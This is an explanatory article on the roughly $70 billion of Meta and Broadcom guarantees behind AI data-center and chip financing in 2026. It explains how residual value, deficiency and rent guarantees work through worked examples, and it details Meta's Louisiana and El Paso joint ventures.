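# The $70 billion of potential hidden credit obligations behind AI data centers and chips, August 2026

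## What did bond investors fear in August 2026?

In mid-August 2026 Bloomberg reported that bond investors were uneasy about roughly $70 billion of guarantees behind the financing of data centers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). These guarantees are promises to cover lenders' losses if someone else fails to pay, or if the asset backing the loan turns out to be worth too little. Judging by the published figures, there appear to be three. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave two of them, for data center campuses in Louisiana and Texas. Broadcom, a chip designer, gave the third, for equipment that the AI developer Anthropic is leasing.

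The $70 billion is the most that the guarantors could have to pay under their contracts if every covered event happened at the worst moment and the buildings and chips then had no resale value. Nobody owes it today, and it is not a forecast of losses. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta called payments on the Louisiana guarantee "not probable" and recorded no liability for them.

News coverage used more alarming language. Bloomberg's headline, quoted in PULSE's *AI Is Driving Up Treasury Yields* (2026), described bond traders as "Agonizing Over $70 Billion of Shadow Credit Backstops". A backstop is a guarantee, and "shadow" means it is off the balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. Long Yue's *AI债务狂潮背后*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest retelling of the Bloomberg report, which it dates to 15 August. It uses an expression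 that translates as "phantom liabilities", meaning obligations that nobody notices in ordinary times and that may become real at the worst time. Both phrases misleadingly suggest concealment. All three guarantees were in public documents before Bloomberg wrote about them, but they were not in the companies' reported debt.

The worried people were professional lenders and the analysts who advise them. Long names Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at the investment firm DoubleLine, who saw financial engineering that hides financial reality, and Brian Gelfand of the asset manager TCW, who did not see this as ordinary lending to safe companies. Analysts at the credit research firm CreditSights were also critical. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson disagreed and thought the guarantors would have to pay only in extreme conditions. It is hard to tell from a few people's views how far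 the worry had spread, but it fit a wider mood. In late July, Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) described bond investors as "slightly twitchy" about borrowing for data centers and reported that the price of insuring against a default by the software and cloud company Oracle had recently hit a record.

### Where the $70 billion comes from

The breakdown comes from *70 ملياراً من «الديون الخفية» تقلق مستثمري سندات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), published on 16 August in the United Arab Emirates newspaper Al Bayan. The article lists three transactions by code name and credits Bloomberg for the figures, but does not add them up. The addition below is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since the three amounts total exactly the 70 billion in the headline.

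| Deal | Guarantor | What the money pays for | Date | Ceiling of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beignet | Meta | Data center campus in Louisiana | October 2025 | about $28 billion |
| Big Sky | Broadcom | AI chips and racks leased to Anthropic | June 2026 | $29 billion |
| Sopaipilla | Meta | Data center campus in El Paso, Texas | July 2026 | about $13 billion |
| Sum | | | | about $70 billion |

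On this reading Meta carries about $41 billion of the total and Broadcom $29 billion.

The three amounts match the guarantees better than the sizes of the deals, although Al Bayan presents them as deal sizes. For El Paso, Meta (2026) announced development costs of about $14 billion, a debt financing of $12.5 billion and a guarantee with a threshold of about $13 billion, so the $13 billion figure is the guarantee, not the loan. That matching amount is also the basis for linking the name Sopaipilla to El Paso. For Louisiana, Meta reported costs of about $27 billion and a guarantee threshold of about $28 billion. Meta set up the joint venture there with the investment firm Blue Owl, and Fortune (2025) gives its name as Beignet. The Broadcom case is the clearest. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the financing, announced a $35 billion transaction, while Broadcom told its shareholders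 of a "maximum exposure of $29 billion".

Some summaries mistakenly include Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, among the companies that carry the $70 billion. CFi.CN's *AI公司700亿影子信用后备担保引发投资者担忧* (2026), for example, describes the liabilities as missing from the balance sheets of Nvidia, Broadcom and other big AI companies. The confusion may have arisen because, in the same week, Nvidia announced a partnership with six American investment firms to provide $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company might support up to 25 percent of the value in suitable cases.

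The $70 billion probably doesn't include what Nvidia announced. Meta and Broadcom already account for the whole sum, and Long reports that the unease about it began before Nvidia's announcement. Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*, a collection of extracts from company filings, quotes Nvidia on $3.5 billion of its own guarantees to early-stage companies for land, power and buildings. Adding those would bring the total to $73.5 billion.

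The dates in the table also help explain why the subject came up when it did. For about eight months, Beignet's $28 billion was the whole total. Broadcom signed its agreement on 8 June 2026 and Meta announced El Paso on 28 July, which brought the total to $70 billion in about seven weeks, and Nvidia followed.

### What a lender relies on

A bond is a tradable loan. The buyer lends money, collects interest at an agreed rate and gets the principal back at the end. Bondholders receive the same interest even if the borrower's profits triple, but they can lose most of the loan if the borrower fails. Professional bond investors therefore spend much of their time studying how a borrower could fail and who else would have a claim on its money if it did.

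Investors who buy ordinary Meta bonds rely on all of Meta's earnings for repayment. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $58.75 billion of these bonds outstanding, all unsecured, meaning that no particular building or machine is pledged as collateral. A lender to a single data center relies on one property and the rent from one tenant, and has no claim on anything else unless someone has promised more.

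Lenders usually make this kind of project loan to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to borrow money and own one set of assets. If the project fails, the lenders ordinarily cannot pursue the vehicle's owners or its tenant for more than those parties agreed to pay. The separation should also make it hard for an owner's other creditors to reach the vehicle's assets if that owner goes bankrupt.

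The vehicle can divide its borrowing into layers, called tranches. The senior tranche has first claim on the available money. The junior tranche takes losses first, so it earns more interest. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade the debt by how likely lenders are to be repaid in full and on time. Grades of BBB- or Baa3 and above count as investment grade. Many cautious institutions, including insurers, can buy large amounts of debt only if it has an investment-grade rating, so a borrower with that rating finds far more lenders and pays them less interest.

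A guarantee from a financially strong company is one way to overcome lenders' doubts. They don't need full confidence in the vehicle, its chips or its tenant if they can rely on Broadcom or Meta. Long reports that Broadcom's guarantee gave Big Sky's senior debt its investment-grade rating.

### One deal from start to finish

The retellings by Long and Al Bayan describe the same basic structure. The numbers here to illustrate it are invented.

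1. A special-purpose vehicle borrows $10 billion, $8 billion of it in a senior tranche and $2 billion in a junior one.
2. The vehicle pays the $10 billion to a chip maker and receives the chips.
3. An AI company leases the chips for five years and pays rent to the vehicle.
4. The vehicle passes the rent on to its lenders as interest and repayments. The debt shrinks as the chips age.
5. If the AI company stops paying, the vehicle leases the chips to someone else or sells them, and the proceeds go to the lenders.
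6. If the lenders are still short, the guarantor pays the difference.

Suppose the AI company stops paying after two years. By then the vehicle has paid the senior tranche down to $4.5 billion and still owes $2 billion on the junior tranche. The used chips sell for $4 billion, which all goes to the senior lenders. They are still owed $0.5 billion, and the junior lenders get nothing. A guarantor pays $0.5 billion if it covered only the senior tranche, or $2.5 billion if it covered both.

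Excluding interest, the guarantor of the senior tranche had a maximum exposure of $8 billion on the first day. That had fallen to $4.5 billion by the time of the default, and the guarantor paid $500 million. The $70 billion is also a maximum exposure. The full amount would come due only if the default happened when exposure was at its peak and the chips were worthless.

Real contracts differ in what triggers a payment. Broadcom's promise is a deficiency guarantee, which works much like the example and covers what remains unpaid after the lessee defaults. Meta's are residual value guarantees, which can require a payment if Meta gives up a lease and the property is then worth less than an agreed amount. Press reports often use "residual value guarantee" for both. The size of Broadcom's risk depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, while the size of Meta's depends on its own decision to stay or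 leave.

### Why a company would guarantee rather than borrow

Meta could have borrowed the money itself, but another $26 billion of bonds would have raised the total it reported in March 2026 by more than two fifths. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the Louisiana arrangement "keeps the debt off of Meta's books" and leaves room on its balance sheet for other AI spending.

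A guarantee is a contingent liability, which a company must meet only if a stated event happens. As long as the company judges that a loss is not probable, American accounting rules generally let it describe the guarantee in the notes to its accounts instead of recording it as a liability.

The arrangement also gives Meta flexibility, which it values because its AI needs may change. Meta initially committed to the Louisiana campus for only four years, with options to renew for up to 20. But rent for the initial terms comes to about $12.3 billion, less than half the cost of building the campus, so lenders could not rely on the signed leases alone. The guarantee gives them close to the security of a long lease, enough that they competed for the deal, according to Bloomberg.

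A chip maker like Broadcom has a simpler motive, which is to sell more chips. Anthropic can afford more of them if lenders accept a lower interest rate. Broadcom helps lower the rate by backing the transaction with its own good credit, without borrowing anything itself.

### What there was to fear

The guarantees protect lenders to Beignet and Big Sky, but for holders of ordinary Meta or Broadcom bonds, they are a possible competing claim on the money that is supposed to repay those bonds, and they do not appear in the companies' reported debt. Meta's guarantees are capped at a total of $41 billion, equal to about 70 percent of the bonds it reported in March. An investor who looked only at Meta's bonds would have missed this commitment and, after finding it, would have had to decide how much of it to count.

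Counting the full amount would overstate the danger, both because the assets should be worth something and because the three ceilings may not apply at the same time. Broadcom expects its exposure to rise as the equipment is installed and to fall as the customer pays rent over five-year terms. Meta's thresholds also decline over time, and its Louisiana leases do not begin until 2029. The two companies' combined exposure may therefore never reach the sum of the three ceilings.

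The $70 billion is too low in another respect, because it covers only guarantees. Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss on the Louisiana venture at $45.99 billion, which includes the $28 billion guarantee, the rent it has promised, its investment in the venture and its future contributions.

The $70 billion is modest compared with the rest of the AI boom's finances. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centers, used to pay for most of their construction with cash from their businesses. They sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, and about $120 billion in 2025 (Chicago Booth, 2026). In the first seven months of 2026, they and related companies such as Nvidia sold $225 billion, according to S&P figures in Fortune (2026). Their commitments outside the reported debt are larger still. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds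 $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the US central bank's count, published in November, of seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees. The $70 billion would be a little over 2 percent of that $3 trillion.

The $70 billion worried bond investors because similar deals could follow. Bank of America strategists, cited by Long, estimated that the financing platform Broadcom had opened with Big Sky could build up $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029. Neither the share of that debt Broadcom would guarantee nor Nvidia's share of the risk in its $500 billion program had been settled, so bondholders had to price in commitments the companies had not yet made.

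## How does a residual value guarantee work?

Reports on AI financing often confuse residual value guarantees and deficiency guarantees with rent guarantees. Different events trigger each type, so two guarantees with the same maximum payout can cost their guarantors very different amounts.

| Promise | Trigger | Amount | Order of payment | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual value guarantee | The lessee leaves or does not renew, and the asset is worth less than agreed | min(cap, max(0, agreed value − market value)) | Sale or valuation first, then the guarantor | The asset's owner and, through it, the lenders |
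| Deficiency guarantee | The lessee defaults, and the collateral does not cover the debt | max(0, guaranteed debt outstanding − recoveries available to it) | New lease or sale first, then the guarantor | Holders of the guaranteed debt |
| Rent guarantee | The lessee misses its rent | Rent due − rent paid, up to any cap | The guarantor pays without waiting for a sale | The owner and its lenders, for as long as the guaranteed lease lasts |

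### When the lessee leaves

Under an ordinary residual value guarantee, the owner of a leased asset receives compensation if the asset is worth less than a specified amount at the end of the lease, according to IASB/FASB's *Lessor accounting* (2011), a staff paper for the international and American accounting rule-setters. The owner can receive this compensation even if nobody defaults. In Louisiana, Meta has to pay only if it leaves the lease, by ending it early or declining to renew it, and the data center is also worth less than a threshold fixed in advance, according to The Star's *Meta seeks data centre financing for AI deal* (2025).

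The "max" in the formula means that the guarantor pays the shortfall, or nothing if there is none, and the "min" limits the payment to the cap. If the agreed value is $70 and the market value is $55, the guarantor pays $15. With a cap of $10, it would pay $10 and the owner would bear the other $5. Establishing the market value requires a sale or an appraisal, and could be the hardest part of the calculation for a huge building with few possible tenants.

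The guarantee payment goes to the asset's owner. Meta (2025) describes a capped cash payment to the joint venture that owns the Louisiana campus. Lenders benefit because the owner has to repay them before it keeps any of the money.

Rating agencies give little or no value to optional lease renewals, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Louisiana financing. Without the guarantee, the agencies would therefore have given little value to Meta's options to extend its four-year leases.

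The guarantee also makes leaving expensive. A lessee that could save $12 by moving to cheaper space would stay if leaving meant paying $15 under the guarantee. Rents elsewhere and the old building's value are likely to fall together, so the guarantee payment tends to rise just when moving becomes attractive.

### When the lessee defaults

A deficiency guarantee covers unpaid debt, not the asset's value. If rent has repaid the whole debt by the end of the lease, the guarantor owes nothing, even if the equipment is worthless.

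The words "available to it" in the formula can greatly affect how much the guarantor owes. If the guaranteed tranche has first claim on the proceeds, every dollar from the sale reduces that amount. If other lenders share the claim equally, some of the money goes to them and the guarantor owes more. The costs of repossessing and selling the equipment reduce the proceeds, and the contract may add unpaid interest to the debt. The guaranteed lenders should get their principal back if the guarantor can pay, but they may have to wait for the sale.

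### When the rent stops

A rent guarantee does not depend on the asset's price. Google gave one for a data center in upstate New York owned by TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner. The tenant was Fluidstack, a smaller company that rents out computing power. Google agreed to pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack defaulted or became insolvent, according to *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In return, Google received rights to acquire up to 14 percent of TeraWulf.

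A rent guarantee protects lenders only until the lease ends. If four years of guaranteed rent reduce an $80 debt to $50, the lenders still need a new tenant or a sale for at least $50 to be fully repaid. A residual value guarantee can cover that remainder, so a short lease may need one even when nobody doubts the tenant's ability to pay.

### Why the names mislead

A guarantee's name does not reliably show its type. The Next Web (2026) calls Broadcom's promise a "residual-value support agreement" but describes a deficiency guarantee, under which Broadcom pays if Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for too little. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* describes the same promise as cover for interest payments, which sounds more like a rent guarantee.

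Two days after the Bloomberg report, Nvidia disclosed another confusing case in a filing. It described "residual value guaranties" for a campus in Ohio where the AI developer OpenAI will be the tenant. Although the name refers to residual value, the trigger is OpenAI's insolvency or failure to pay. Under the filing's formula, quoted in Universal Asset Owners (2026), each lease has a minimum value, and Nvidia generally pays whatever part of it a new tenant or buyer does not cover, which is close to a deficiency guarantee. The Next Web titled its article *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, but NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual-value commitment, so the contract probably combines more than one type of guarantee.

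### One asset, three sales

The following invented example leaves out interest and selling costs. A special-purpose vehicle buys an asset for $100, using $80 of debt and $20 from its owners. A guarantor gives a deficiency guarantee on the full $80. The lessee then defaults and the vehicle sells the asset.

| | Debt outstanding | Sale price | Guarantor pays | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sale soon after the start | $80 | $90 | $0 | $10 |
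| Poor sale soon after the start | $80 | $50 | $30 | $0 |
| Same poor price after rent has repaid $35 | $45 | $50 | $0 | $5 |

The lenders are repaid in full in all three cases. The last two sales both bring in $50, but the guarantor pays $30 in one and nothing in the other. A low resale price costs the guarantor nothing if the remaining debt is even lower.

The outcome therefore depends on how fast the debt is repaid compared with how fast the asset loses value. In the next table, rent repays $16 of the debt each year. One asset loses 20 percent of its remaining value every year and the other loses 45 percent. The "cost" columns show, to the nearest dollar, what the guarantor would pay if the lessee defaulted at that point and the vehicle sold the asset immediately.

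| End of year | Debt | Slow-falling asset | Cost | Fast-falling asset | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 1 | $64 | $80 | $0 | $55 | $9 |
| 2 | $48 | $64 | $0 | $30 | $18 |
| 3 | $32 | $51 | $0 | $17 | $15 |
| 4 | $16 | $41 | $0 | $9 | $7 |
| 5 | $0 | $33 | $0 | $5 | $0 |

The slow-falling asset is always worth more than the debt. With the fast-falling asset, a default would cost the guarantor the most at the end of the second year. The guarantor's maximum exposure peaks at $80 on the first day, because it is calculated as if the asset were worth nothing. An investor who tracked only maximum exposure would therefore think the risk was falling over the first two years, when the likely payout was rising.

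The guarantor's loss also depends on the repayment schedule. If the lessee paid only interest for two years, the debt would still be $80. A default at that point would cost the guarantor $16 on the asset that loses value slowly and $50 on the one that loses value quickly.

A residual value guarantee covers the shortfall between an asset's value and an agreed value, rather than the debt. If the agreed value were $60 after two years, a lessee that left would owe nothing on the slow-falling asset, worth $64, and $30 on the fast-falling one, worth $30. Meta says its maximum payment under the El Paso guarantee would equal the shortfall between the property's fair value at the time and a threshold that decreases over the years. Because the falling threshold allows for ordinary aging, Meta would pay only if the campus had lost value faster than the contract allows.

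### Why the promise is a put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the strike price is $80 and the market price falls to $50, that right is worth $30. If the market price is $90, the holder has no reason to use it. The company that grants the right has "written" the option.

A guarantor is in the position of the option's writer. For a deficiency guarantee, the strike price is the debt still outstanding. A lender owed $80 recovers the sale price or $80, whichever is less, and the guarantor adds the rest:

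min(debt, sale price) + max(0, debt − sale price) = debt

If the asset sells for $50, the guarantor pays the other $30, so the lender still receives $80. The lender also receives $80 if the asset sells for $90, and the guarantor pays nothing. A risky loan plus the option is therefore as good as a loan to the guarantor. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used this equivalence to price guarantees, with mathematics that economists had recently developed for share options.

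The guarantor gains only what it receives for the promise, such as a fee, lower rent or extra sales, while its loss grows as the asset's value falls. Some leases also give the lessee any rise in the asset's value. The owner then receives the same fixed sum whether the asset's value rises or falls, and the IASB/FASB staff treat that arrangement as equivalent to a final rent payment.

According to *Loan Guarantees* (Pizzutilo and Calò, 2015), such an option is worth more if the debt is larger, lenders expect to recover less from the borrower, that recovery is more uncertain, or the guarantee lasts longer. It is worth less if the guarantor might fail too.

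Uncertainty about an asset's future price has a surprisingly large effect on the value of a guarantee. For example, a guarantor might promise that an asset will be worth at least $80 on a certain date, when everyone expects it to be worth $100. With interest rates at zero and volatility (roughly the size of a typical yearly price swing) at 20 percent, the standard option formula gives a value of about $1.20 for a one-year promise and $6.40 for a four-year promise. If volatility is 40 percent, the four-year promise is worth about $19. The expected price is $100 in all three cases, so a guarantor that looked only at that price would conclude that the promise cost it nothing.

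A deficiency guarantee costs less than this because it pays only if the lessee also defaults. The difference depends on how often defaults and low prices happen together. Suppose the lessee has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and the asset has a 20 percent chance of selling for $40 less than the debt, with no shortfall otherwise. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 2 percent and the guarantor's expected cost is $0.80. If the price is low in 70 percent of defaults, with the overall chance of each unchanged, the chance of both is 7 percent and the expected cost rises to $2.80.

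The second case looks more realistic for AI chips. A large AI developer is most likely to stop paying when demand for computing is weak, and used chips would probably be cheap then. But a developer could also fail because of its own problems while its rivals were short of chips, in which case the guarantor might lose very little.

Unlike the writer of an ordinary put option, Meta has a large say in whether its guarantees can be used, because it is also the tenant. It can avoid a claim by staying and paying rent, even for space it no longer needs. This makes the guarantees safer for Meta than the option formula implies, though the rent may cost Meta more than the claim would have.

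### How a guarantee lowers the interest rate

Lenders charge a weak borrower extra interest to make up for the losses they expect. A guarantor removes most of those losses, so they can charge less. For the borrower, Pizzutilo and Calò value a guarantee as the interest saved:

value of guarantee = present value of interest without it − present value of interest with it

Present value is what a future payment is worth today, which is less than its face amount because a dollar paid later is worth less than a dollar paid now. Suppose a guarantee reduces the rate on a five-year, $80 loan from 8 percent to 6 percent, with all principal due at the end. The borrower saves $1.60 a year, or $8 in all, which is worth about $6.70 today at a 6 percent discount rate. The borrower gains if the guarantee costs less than that.

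Pizzutilo and Calò argue that in a perfectly efficient market it would have to pay exactly that, and neither borrower nor lender would gain anything. They argue that guarantees exist because markets are not perfectly efficient. Lenders may misjudge a borrower, or refuse to lend to a new and risky business at any interest rate. A chip maker probably knows more than an ordinary insurer about what its chips will be worth, and it profits from selling them, so it can afford to charge less for the guarantee than the risk would justify. This is an old sales method, and the IASB/FASB staff found that manufacturers gave residual value guarantees as an incentive to buy their products.

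A guarantee can also raise the debt's credit rating. The Bank for International Settlements notes in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that guarantees from highly rated technology companies help give some data center debt investment-grade features. According to Clifford Chance, a bond's rating can follow the hyperscaler's own if the hyperscaler rents the campus directly for the life of the bond and adds either a residual value guarantee or a full guarantee of the lease.

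More limited support does less to raise a bond's rating. TeraWulf's bonds were rated below investment grade and paid 7.75 percent interest despite Google's promise, Quinn Emanuel reports. Clifford Chance describes a pattern that may explain this. When a hyperscaler's support is capped or begins only when rent payments do, bondholders still carry risks such as unfinished construction, so the rating depends on the project's own risks.

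Lenders may also prefer a strong tenant to a strong guarantor. Clifford Chance compares two similar data center bonds, neither of them Meta's, sold about six weeks apart. The bond with an investment-grade hyperscaler as tenant paid about 0.2 percentage points less interest than the one with an unrated tenant guaranteed by a hyperscaler. The gap is small, and timing and protections against construction problems also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

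When a lender accepts a guarantee, the IASB/FASB staff say, part of its asset risk becomes credit risk. The lender then depends less on the price of used chips and more on the guarantor's ability to pay.

### Aircraft, cars and buildings

Leasing companies used guarantees like these long before AI data centers existed. In 2011, IASB/FASB staff found that most came from the makers of new equipment. In the staff's example, an aircraft maker guarantees that a plane will be worth 100 after a ten-year lease. If the plane is worth 40 at that point, the maker pays the owner 60. If it is worth 150, the maker pays nothing and the owner keeps the profit.

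The Next Web compares Nvidia's promise to a car lease, but the comparison fits only "open-end" leases, which are more common for company fleets. Under these, the lessee covers the shortfall if the car is worth less than expected at the end of the lease. Under an ordinary consumer lease, the driver can return the car and the leasing company bears that loss. Regulators have also used guarantees to limit how much a lessor can rely on resale prices. *What is required if you rely on an estimated residual*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows American credit unions to count on a resale value of up to 25 percent of the original cost. A financially capable party, such as the manufacturer or a well-rated insurer, must guarantee anything above that.

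The closest precedent for Meta's deals is the synthetic lease, which many American companies used in the 1990s. A company rented a building from a special-purpose vehicle and guaranteed most of the building's value at the end of the lease.

Aircraft lessors can also buy this protection from an insurance company. National Law Review's *Use of Residual-Value Insurance to Support Debt Repayment in Leveraged Aircraft Leases* (2020) describes policies for loans that the rent does not fully repay. The insured amount equals the loan balance scheduled to remain at the end of the lease. The premium depends on how far off that date is and how far the aircraft's expected value exceeds the insured amount. The insurer covers the risk of a weak market but not the risk that the lessee defaults. It pays less if the aircraft is returned in poor condition, and it can refuse to pay if the defects are bad enough.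 After paying in full, it can take the aircraft, store it and wait for prices to recover.

Little of that applies to chips. Broadcom's guarantee is meant to cover a default. Waiting for a better market also works poorly for chips, because newer and faster models keep appearing while they sit in storage. The plane in the IASB/FASB example has 15 years of its 25-year useful life left when its lease ends, while a five-year lease may use up most of a chip's valuable life. Lenders also have decades of resale prices for aircraft and cars, but only a few years for large AI systems.

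Data center buildings are more like aircraft in this respect. NVIDIA expects the Ohio site to house several generations of its chips over 20 years, since the land, power supply and building shell outlast the machines inside. The buildings' value still depends on demand for computing power in that location, but a lender can reasonably leave part of a building's cost unpaid when the first lease ends, whereas with chips it is much safer if the rent repays nearly all of the debt during the lease.

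## What has Meta guaranteed for its data centers in Louisiana and Texas?

Both of Meta's guarantees cover assets that age slowly, namely buildings and the power and cooling systems inside them. Meta rents both campuses and owns a fifth of each.

### Who owns and who borrows in Louisiana

Meta's Louisiana campus, Hyperion, is in Richland Parish, in the northeast of the state. Bloomberg gives its size as 4 million square feet. Funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80 percent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta holds 20 percent. In October 2025 the partners agreed to split about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportion, or about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

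Meta said in its announcement that the money would pay for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. It did not list servers or chips. Meta will presumably install its own, and would have to move or abandon them if it left.

Meta had already started building, so it contributed land and unfinished construction to the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. This payment probably returned part of Meta's contribution to bring its stake down to 20 percent, rather than giving it a profit. If $7 billion bought 80 percent, the whole venture was worth $8.75 billion after the payment, and Meta's 20 percent was worth $1.75 billion. Meta would therefore have contributed about $4.75 billion of assets before receiving the $3 billion. This is consistent with Meta's accounts, which valued its stake at $1.83 billion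 at the end of 2025.

Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by borrowing through a special-purpose vehicle, Beignet Investor LLC, which sold about $27 billion of bonds. The bonds mature in 2049 and pay about 6.6 percent interest, 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds paid. S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta's own AA-. Funds run by Pimco, a large bond investment firm, bought about $18 billion of the bonds, or two-thirds of the total, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). Quinn Emanuel names BlackRock and Apollo among the other lenders and calls the transaction the largest private credit deal for a data center up to that time. Private credit is lending by investment firms outside the banks and the public bond market.

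Beignet probably holds only Blue Owl's 80 percent of the venture. Meta said in its announcement that the bonds provided part of the capital Blue Owl raised, which suggests this structure, and the Texas deal works the same way. Quinn Emanuel, however, describes Beignet as the jointly owned company that holds the data center. The difference matters to bondholders because, if Beignet holds only Blue Owl's stake, its income is its share of what the venture pays out, and it has no direct claim to all of Meta's rent.

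Beignet's debt and about $3 billion of equity total $30 billion, around $8 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the development costs. Interest probably accounts for most of the difference. The bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest, and Meta's leases do not start until 2029, so Beignet needs roughly $6 billion to $7 billion to pay its lenders before it receives any rent.

### A four-year lease under a 24-year bond

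Each property on the campus has its own lease, with a first term of four years. Meta can leave when a term ends. If it renews for the full 20 years, the leases run to 2049, when the bonds mature. Rent for the first terms totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta also mentions in its accounts the possibility of terminating a lease, but does not give the conditions.

The first four years of rent would leave most of the bond debt unpaid. Even if all the rent went to bondholders, more than half would cover interest, and about $21 billion of the debt would remain in 2033. The actual balance would be higher because the venture has other costs and Meta owns a fifth of it.

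One way to illustrate the problem over the full 20 years is to assume that Beignet repays $27 billion in equal annual installments, starting when the leases do. The actual schedule may differ.

| Year in which Meta could leave | Years of rent paid | Debt still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 4 | about $24 billion |
| 2037 | 8 | about $20 billion |
| 2041 | 12 | about $15 billion |
| 2045 | 16 | about $8 billion |
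| 2049 | 20 | $0 |

Without a guarantee, bondholders would depend on Meta renewing its lease four times in a row, or on another tenant paying a similar rent. Schmedders cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the project will have $1.12 available for every $1 it owes on the debt. If the available cash fell by more than about 11 percent, it would no longer cover what the project owes. A new tenant might well want a larger discount than that on a campus designed for Meta, particularly if Meta had left because computing capacity was plentiful.

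The guarantee fills this gap for the first 16 years of operations, so it should cover an exit in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. If Meta renews in 2045, it commits to paying rent until the bonds mature, and the lenders no longer need the guarantee. Once the campus opens, the lenders therefore always have either a signed lease with Meta or its promise about the property's value. Because Meta makes both commitments, S&P could rate the bonds close to Meta's own rating.

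It is also why bad news about Meta affects the bonds even when nothing has changed at the campus. Schmedders reports that S&P later gave Meta a negative outlook, a warning that it might lower the rating, and did the same for the vehicles behind both data centers.

### What Meta would owe if it left

Besides Meta's departure and a fair value below the threshold, a payment depends on "certain other conditions" that Meta's accounts do not list.

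Meta discloses only that the threshold starts at about $28 billion and decreases over time, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose that Meta leaves in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to $24 billion and the campus is worth $18 billion. Meta would pay the $6 billion difference. Renewing for another four years would cost about $12.3 billion if the rent stayed the same, and Meta might face another shortfall in 2037. Meta would probably pay the $6 billion and leave if it had no use for the campus, but it might prefer to stay if it still needed even part of it.

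The $28 billion is the sum of separate thresholds for each property, and according to the accounts, any payment is calculated property by property. This could cost Meta more than a single guarantee for the whole campus. Suppose two buildings had thresholds of $10 billion each, and one was worth $12 billion and the other $7 billion. Together they would fall short by only $1 billion. But if Meta left both and the contract did not let the surplus on one offset the shortfall on the other, Meta would owe $3 billion. However, separate leases also let Meta keep the buildings it needs and give up the rest.

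### Why the guarantee is larger than the bond issue

The guarantee is capped at $28 billion, about $1 billion more than the debt. The amounts can differ because the guarantee covers the property's value rather than the debt. Meta has not explained how the partners chose the cap.

The Texas deal has $12.5 billion of debt and a threshold of about $13 billion. In both deals the threshold is about 4 percent above the debt, although in Texas it is below the cost of construction. The partners therefore seem to have set the threshold by adding a small margin to what the lenders would need, perhaps to cover unpaid interest and the expense of a sale. The published amounts are rounded, so the two percentages may be less close than they appear.

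The margin protects bondholders only if they can collect nearly all of the money. If the sale proceeds and the guarantee payment totaled $28 billion and the venture split them 80/20, Blue Owl's side would get $22.4 billion, well short of $27 billion. The contracts presumably give the lenders a stronger claim, since the bonds would otherwise hardly merit an A+ rating. Meta's announcements do not describe how the venture would divide a payment.

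### What Meta repeated in El Paso

By early May 2026 Meta had hired Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan to raise money for a second campus, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The project is called Sopaipilla. Quartz (2026) identifies the owner of the El Paso campus as Project Sopaipilla Holdings, which confirms that the $13 billion in Bloomberg's total is for that campus.

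The campus will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Meta will at first be its only occupant. Meta's partner, the investment firm BlackRock, was one of the lenders in Louisiana and is the majority owner in Texas, through its infrastructure and private credit businesses.

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
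| Owners | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Development costs | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Debt | about $27 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Sale of the debt | Privately, with Pimco as anchor lender | Offered more widely to bond investors |
| Start | Leases begin in 2029 | First capacity due in 2028 |
| Meta's lease | 4 years, renewable up to 20 | 4 years, renewable up to 20 |
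| Initial guarantee threshold | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Length of guarantee | First 16 years of operations | First 16 years of the lease |

Meta disclosed more of the opening cash flows this time. It contributed land and construction worth about $2.3 billion and received about $1 billion back, while BlackRock put in about $4.9 billion. That left Meta with $1.3 billion of the venture's $6.2 billion, or about a fifth, so here too the payment to Meta brought its contribution in line with its stake.

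The borrower is a holding company on BlackRock's side of the venture. Its $12.5 billion of debt exceeds BlackRock's $11.2 billion share of the development costs, but the excess is proportionally smaller than for Hyperion in Louisiana. That would make sense if part of the debt covers interest during construction, because El Paso should open about two years after its bond sale, and Hyperion more than three years after its own.

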